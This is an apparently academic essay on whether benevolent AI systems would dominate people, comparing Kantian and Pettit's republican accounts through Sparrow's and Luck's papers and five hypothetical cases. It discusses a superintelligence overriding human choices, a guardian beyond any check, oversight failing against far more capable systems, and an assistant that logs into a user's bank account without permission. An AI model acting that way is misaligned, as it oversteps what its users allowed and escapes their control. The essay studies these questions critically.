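He asks whether Sparrow's argument would also give us a reason to hope that God doesn't exist. He means God as the philosopher Richard Swinburne describes him, who is all-powerful, all-knowing and free from irrational influences, and therefore perfectly good. It doesn't matter whether this God has ever intervened in the world, as long as he could.

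Luck finds that all of Sparrow's points also apply to God. God would interfere only for good reasons, but so would a benevolent dictator. God might first ask what we wanted, but we couldn't overthrow him if he ignored the answer, or look him in the eye as equals. Sparrow also doubts whether an AI that couldn't form certain desires would be an agent. Luck points out that God can't form immoral desires, and people don't usually conclude that he isn't an agent.

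So anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should hope that there is no God, whether or not they believe in one. Some people would readily accept this. The journalist Christopher Hitchens, who called himself an antitheist, compared living under God to life in a celestial North Korea. But someone who would like God to exist has to reject part of the argument, and Luck suggests rejecting the claim that we should want to be completely free.

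Luck also cites a passage in *Republicanism* where Pettit wonders whether only god-like or machine-like creatures could sustain the republic he describes. Luck thinks Pettit may be more willing than Sparrow to trust such beings, though he allows that the remark may be rhetorical. I think the passage gives Luck little support. Pettit is asking whether human beings are good enough to maintain a republic's rules. Angels serving as its judges would have only the powers its constitution gave them, whereas Luck's God isn't under any constitution.

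In a footnote to *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant considers how far human equality extends to higher beings. He imagines a great Aeon, the most exalted being in the world apart from God. If the Aeon and I each do our duty in our own posts, Kant sees no reason why it should have only the right to command and I only the duty to obey (8:350). He makes an exception for God because God is the only being to whom the concept of duty doesn't apply.

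A superintelligence that people built would surely be more like the Aeon than like God, so on Kant's view its superior mind would give it no right to command us. A Kantian can therefore reject the AI's authority without hoping that God doesn't exist.

It also matters who puts us under the AI's power. Nobody brings God into existence, and Pettit says something similar about the existence of the state, but he couldn't say it about a superintelligence that a company had decided to build. Luck asks what we should want to exist, while Sparrow draws a practical conclusion about what researchers should do.

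Luck describes two futures to show that we shouldn't want complete freedom. In both, a friendly superintelligence helps humanity become rich and decadent, and humanity then decides to attack any alien civilisation that might threaten its luxury. In the first, the AI can't act against human interests, and humanity destroys or subjugates all other sentient life. In the second, the AI stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is clearly better, even though the AI dominates us in it.

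In Luck's example, an AI stops humanity from enslaving aliens. Kant and Pettit both allow force against people who are about to enslave others, and neither regards this as controlling the would-be enslavers for their own good. The example raises a difficulty for Pettit, because he wants the people to check whoever has power, and here the people are the danger. But the AI's power affects the aliens too. If they shared control of the AI, it could stop humanity without being anyone's unchecked master.

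Luck's other example is parenting. He cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that children can't have proper care and intimacy unless their parents have some power to dominate them. She concludes that children should have the least dominating upbringing that still gives them these things. Luck uses the example only to show that domination is sometimes permissible, and he says explicitly that he isn't comparing adults to children. Kant would agree that parents have authority over their children, but that authority ends when the children grow up, and people would not outgrow a superintelligence's control.

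Luck concludes that we should want to be "optimally" free, meaning as free as possible under an AI that could still interfere when it was right to do so. He adds that Pettit thinks non-domination comes in degrees.

This is the weakest part of his reply. On Pettit's account, an AI can't give people more freedom just by holding back. If it interfered once a century instead of once a day, they would have more latitude, but it would have just as much power over them. To make them freer, it would have to give up some of that power, for example by giving them a switch that it couldn't disable. It might keep only the power to prevent atrocities, under rules that someone else could enforce. That would fit what Gheaus says about parents, but it would make the AI much less like God and more like a constitutional court.

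Luck and Sparrow therefore disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Both think a friendly superintelligence would dominate us and that this could sometimes be acceptable. Sparrow thinks the loss of freedom would always count against building it. Luck thinks the loss wouldn't count against building it if the AI were the right kind of agent, though he isn't confident that the AI would be. Someone who accepts Pettit's account should side with Sparrow, because the AI's virtue would make us safer but still leave us in the AI's power.

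A more recent paper, *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, also concludes from Pettit's work that a perfectly benevolent superintelligence would dominate people who had no effective way to contest its decisions. Its reason, which Sparrow doesn't give, is that people can contest a decision only if they can tell whether it is arbitrary, and they may be unable to judge this when the decision-maker thinks far better than they do. The paper calls for new normative theory to address this. *Digital Domination* (2025) makes the republican case against algorithms that are already in use.

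Kantian writing on AI has tended to address other questions. *Kant in the 21st Century*, for example, is about how AI may change work and the dependence that comes with it. Wright (2022) comes closer in *Rightful Machines*, arguing that designers of autonomous machines should start with duties of right, which everyone could accept, rather than duties of virtue, which people dispute in particular cases. For Kant, helping others is a duty of virtue, so a machine built as Wright proposes would have to respect people's rights before it tried to improve their lives. A friendly superintelligence that put their happiness first would have the same fault as Kant's fatherly ruler.

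### Whose choice is it?

Both accounts object to being under someone else's will, so we need to know whether an AI system expresses its own will or that of the company or government that runs it.

Pettit counts something as an agent if it can reliably achieve a goal as circumstances change, guided by its representations of its surroundings. He has people, states and committees in mind, but a capable AI system could meet this definition too. It wouldn't need to be good at planning, since Pettit says even a team of lifeguards with a ready plan for each kind of emergency could dominate swimmers if it had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim.

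He also says that an agent can't dominate anyone without knowing about its power. On this view, an AI system that could seize control of the electricity grid, but hadn't worked out that it could, wouldn't yet dominate the people who depend on the grid. It would start to dominate them once it worked this out, possibly without anyone else noticing.

A Kantian would ask whether the system can choose, in Kant's sense. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can. If it can't, it is a means other people use for their purposes, and those people commit any wrong done through it.

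*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) describes a hypothetical personal assistant that won't let you buy meat because its built-in norms forbid it. According to the paper, the main potential coercers are the people who chose those norms, even though they never deal with you directly. Whether they actually coerce you also depends on background conditions.

A Kantian would probably say that the company may refuse to order meat for you, just as a vegetarian grocer may refuse to sell it, but may not block your bank card when you try to buy it elsewhere. Pettit would probably ask instead whether you had any other practical way to shop.

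The cases below assume that the control expresses the choice of the AI or its operator. Neo-republicans usually hold that only agents can dominate, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If the control expressed nobody's choice, as when a program with no purposes kept running after everyone who could direct it had died, both accounts would treat it like a flood, which can trap people without being their master. People could still complain about anyone who had carelessly started it, or who could stop it and didn't.

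### Five cases

Each case assumes that the system means well and knows what is good for people, because the question is whether even benevolent control is objectionable. Asterisks mark verdicts reached by applying an account's definitions to the case. The other verdicts follow Sparrow or *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*.

| Case | Kantian verdict | Pettit's verdict | Do they agree? |
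|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A guardian that could interfere at will but never does | People are unfree if it is entitled to direct them; if it isn't, their rights are insecure* | It dominates people | Yes, on different grounds, if it is entitled; otherwise only in part |
| 2. A guardian forced from outside to follow people's avowed interests | It wrongs people when it overrides their choices about what is theirs* | It doesn't dominate them on the 1997 version; on the 2012 version it does, unless they control it* | No on the 1997 version; on the 2012 version, only if people lack control |
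| 3. A law-abiding system with vast unused abilities and weak checks | It has taken nothing from anyone, but their rights are insecure* | It dominates people, to the extent that the checks are weak* | They disagree about whether people are unfree, but agree on stronger checks |
| 4. A company's assistant that harmlessly uses an account without permission and can be stopped at once | The company wrongs the account's owner* | There is little or no domination* | No |
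| 5a. A system in public office, with working means of contest | People have no master, if the law respects their rights* | It doesn't dominate people, if they share control of it equally* | Yes, on different grounds |
| 5b. The same system, without working means of contest | For Ripstein, people have no master, but little assurance of their rights* | It dominates people | No |

### Abilities that nobody can check

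Suppose the guardian in the first case watches over a city. It can freeze any bank account, lock any door and change what appears on any screen, and nobody can stop it. It has never done any of these things. On Pettit's account, the city's residents live as they like only because the guardian lets them.

The Kantian verdict depends on the city's laws. If they make the guardian responsible for the good of every adult and entitle it to use its powers as it sees fit, the people are in the same position as a kind master's slaves, even though the guardian has never given an order. They are then unfree both on Pettit's account, because the guardian has the power to interfere with them, and on Ripstein's, because the law entitles it to do so.

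If the law gives the guardian no such authority, the guardian is more like the strong man in the valley, except that the state could send a constable to deal with him and has nobody to send against the guardian. Kant thought people could be assured of their rights only under a common authority with the power to bind everyone. The city's government can't bind the guardian, even if it has that power over its citizens, so the citizens and the guardian are still in what Kant calls a state of nature.

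Kant also thought that people who can't avoid living side by side do wrong by choosing to stay outside a common authority, even if they never injure one another (6:307–308). A guardian that kept itself out of the law's reach would do wrong in this way, as would a company that kept it there. A Kantian therefore has a serious complaint about the unauthorised guardian, but the complaint is about the missing authority. Pettit would still object if the city passed a law placing the guardian under the courts without giving them a way to enforce their orders against it.

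For the third case, suppose a company owns a system that runs a region's electricity and payments but has no role as a guardian. It obeys every law, and inspectors visit regularly but understand only part of what it does. If it broke the law, they would probably find out too late, and they couldn't keep the power on without it.

If the system obeys the law only because it is disposed to, people depend on that disposition. A defender might say that its respect for the law still distinguishes it from a kind master, who needn't respect anything. Pettit would say that it dominates people anyway, though less than the guardian dominates the city, because the inspectors might catch it. The Kantian would say that the system hasn't yet decided how anyone's body or belongings are used, but that the state must be able to guarantee that it won't. Both would want better inspectors and a backup for the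 grid, but only Pettit would say that the region's people are already unfree because they lack them.

The system also has powers it can use legally. For example, the company might be allowed to close a customer's account for no reason or stop serving an unprofitable town. Maas, in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, follows Pettit in arguing that AI systems that look fairly innocent can dominate citizens of digital societies, because those citizens' basic liberties increasingly depend on such systems. This fits the payment system well, since someone who can't pay for anything can hardly move house, change jobs or join a club.

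A Kantian would usually let the company decide whom to serve, just as the garage owner may decide what to do with his garage. But if nobody in the region could spend their own money without the company's permission, its customers would be in much the same position as the woman whose neighbours owned all the land around her house. Ripstein thinks the state has to give her a public road. By the same reasoning, it should make sure people have another way to pay, perhaps by keeping cash in use. The Kantian would then also object to the system's lawful power, but only because people depended on it so completely.

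### Following what people say they want

The guardian in the second case manages people's savings and can block their payments. A court checks that it serves the interests its clients say they have, and can replace it if it doesn't. Sparrow's argument doesn't apply, because he assumes that nothing could force a superintelligence to do anything. For the court to be able to replace the guardian, either the guardian must be less capable than a superintelligence, or the court must have an equally capable system on its side, and somebody would then have to check that system too.

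Suppose a client says that buying a house matters more to her than anything else she could do with her money. A month later, she wants to spend £900 on a trip, and the guardian blocks the payment. The verdicts are the same as for the swimmer who found the lake locked. On the 1997 version of Pettit's account, the guardian probably doesn't dominate the client, but on the 2012 version it does, unless she has a share in controlling it. On the Kantian account, the guardian wrongs her because the money is hers.

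A human trustee might have to go by what she said last month, but an AI system could ask her again at the time of payment. If it asked and then did as she said, it would be her servant on both accounts, and a useful one. If it asked but followed last month's answer because that one was more considered, it would be choosing between her wishes for her. The Kantian thinks she should make that choice herself. She could do so in advance by telling the system to ignore her when she is tempted, as long as she could cancel the arrangement later, perhaps after a few days' notice.

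A system that talks to people every day could also influence what they say they want. It might remind the client of her house whenever she looked at flights, until she no longer mentioned trips. The court would then find that the guardian's actions matched her stated interests. Pettit counts manipulation as interference, so he could object if the reminders distorted her view of her options. But the 1997 version would then need a court that could tell information from manipulation, which is much harder than comparing payments with what she says she wants.

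Pettit's 2012 version would also find no domination if the clients controlled the guardian together, even if they voted to let it block payments that would delay a client's chosen goal. The Kantian would still object on behalf of the woman who wanted her trip, for the same reason that Kant would object to a town that voted to close its lake for the swimmers' own good. The accounts therefore agree about the guardian only when its clients don't control it.

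### A harmless use of someone's account

In the fourth case, the Kantian objects and Pettit has little to say. Suppose a company supplies a woman with an AI assistant for answering her email. One night, without asking, it logs in to her bank account to check for fraud. It finds none, changes nothing, keeps no record and tells nobody. The bank alerts her immediately, and she can block the assistant's access with one tap.

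On the Kantian view, the company has wronged her as Ripstein wrongs the stranger whose bed he naps in. She was entitled to decide what anyone used the account for, and the company decided without her. Its good intentions make no difference, and neither does her ability to stop it, because it had already used the account before she could object.

Pettit's account gives a different result because the assistant hasn't removed, replaced or misrepresented any of her options for using her money. The company also has no power over her that it could use at will, since the alert and the tap let her stop it within a few seconds.

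Pettit could say that the assistant took away her option to keep everyone else out of her account that night. Privacy matters for living well, so a society might count that option among the basic liberties. The assistant would then have interfered with her. But on his account there would still be little domination, because she has an effective check on the assistant. He could call the login wrong on other grounds, such as breach of contract, without calling it a serious loss of freedom. I find the Kantian explanation more natural, because most people would be annoyed by the login even if they knew it could never happen again.

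If the assistant has no purposes of its own, the people who set it up are responsible for the wrong. Williams (2025) argues in *Kant Incorporated* that companies threaten Kant's principle that no citizen should have greater legal rights than any other, because some people exercise a company's legal powers without having the same liabilities as private individuals. An employee who logged in to a customer's bank account from home might be prosecuted, but if he designs an assistant that logs in to a million accounts, perhaps only the company will have to pay. Kant's principle implies that the law shouldn't let him use the company's assistant to do what it forbids him to do himself.

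### Machines in public office

In the last case, a statute puts an AI system in charge of allocating public housing. If people can effectively contest its decisions, a family denied housing can appeal to a judge who understands the decision and can reverse it, and the legislature can change the rules or bring back human officials.

On Ripstein's account, the system is no more the family's master than a human housing officer would be, because it decides on everyone's behalf under a public law. Pettit reaches the same verdict if citizens have an equal share in controlling the statute, the courts and the system. A family that has to wait for a flat can then regard the wait as tough luck.

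Whether the two accounts agree depends on what the law requires the system to do. Suppose a statute requires it to move frail but mentally competent old people into care homes because they would live longer there. A woman of eighty appeals, and the judge finds that the system has applied the statute correctly and that she would live longer in a home. Kant would say that the statute wrongs her because it forces her to accept the state's idea of her happiness. Pettit could protect her choice of where to live by counting it as a basic liberty, but her ability to contest the decision wouldn't be enough to protect it.

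In the version where people have no working way to contest its decisions, the housing system is too complicated for judges to review. The arguments about the water authority apply here too, and Pettit's 2026 paper helps to show what kind of power the system has. He distinguishes three powers a state might have over its citizens: to keep them in the country, to treat individuals differently in like cases, and to choose whatever laws it wants for everyone.

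The housing system can't keep anyone in the country, and the legislature writes its rules. But it might be able to treat like cases differently. If it were biased against one family, it could put them at the bottom of the list without anyone noticing. Auditors who didn't understand its reasoning might still compare thousands of its decisions and find that it was turning down too many families of one religion. They would find it much harder to show that it had treated a particular family unfairly. Audits would therefore protect groups better than individuals, and Pettit wants every individual to be protected.

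*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* identifies a further problem for Pettit, who relies on several separate checks. With human officials, a court may catch what a legislature misses. The paper argues that such checks begin to fail together when applied to a radically more capable system, because they all depend on people's ability to oversee it. Adding another court or committee wouldn't help much if its members couldn't understand the system either.

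The paper also says that people who hold a power to override the system must be able to use it with the abilities they have. A simple off switch would meet this condition. It would help with housing, since a city could go back to human officials within weeks, but less with water, since nobody else could keep the supply running. Even for housing, people could use the switch to stop the system but not to correct its treatment of one family. Pettit would therefore regard the switch as a useful last resort, but not a replacement for appeals.

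Kantians disagree about the system whose decisions people can't contest. Ripstein's account suggests that people have no master if the system serves only a public purpose under a valid law. Gregory thinks that even a machine that made perfect laws would dominate people, because they would have no part in making those laws. His objection applies most clearly when the machine makes the rules, and less clearly to a housing system that only carries out a statute the citizens consented to in his sense. But if nobody can tell whether the system follows the statute, the citizens can't tell whether they are living under the law they consented to.

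### Kolodny's answer

Niko Kolodny would give a third verdict in all these cases, because he thinks only natural persons can subordinate anyone. An AI system isn't a natural person, so neither the city's guardian nor the housing system could rank above the people it controls. Pettit discusses Kolodny's view in relation to states and other collective bodies, so applying it to AI is an inference.

The people who run the system could still subordinate citizens. Pettit quotes Kolodny's remark that the state, without its "robes and badges," is "other people," and so is a company. If the guardian's owners enjoyed having a whole city at their mercy, or accepted presents from citizens who were afraid of them, Kolodny could say that they subordinated the citizens. He would have less to say against the bank login, which was brief and easy to stop. About the housing system, he would ask, for instance,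 whether the officials in charge acted for impersonal reasons and had to answer to the citizens.

Kolodny's view gives a strange result if nobody runs the system. Suppose a slave owner dies and leaves his estate to an AI that has purposes of its own. The slaves still work in the same fields and need permission for the same things. Kolodny would have to say that they are not subordinate to the AI, although they might still be subordinate to other people who looked down on them. He could still object to the AI's power, because he accepts that being under an alien power may be objectionable in itself. But he thinks inferiority is the more important complaint, and the slaves would not have that complaint about the AI.

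Kolodny thinks that nobody can rank below a state or a company. This is plausible, but it is less plausible that nobody can rank below a single AI system that talks to people one at a time, gives them orders and expects them to obey. Sparrow's comparison with pets suggests that people might well feel they rank below such a system. Kolodny could allow for this by extending his account to artificial agents that have relationships with people, but he would have to give up his claim that only natural persons can subordinate us.
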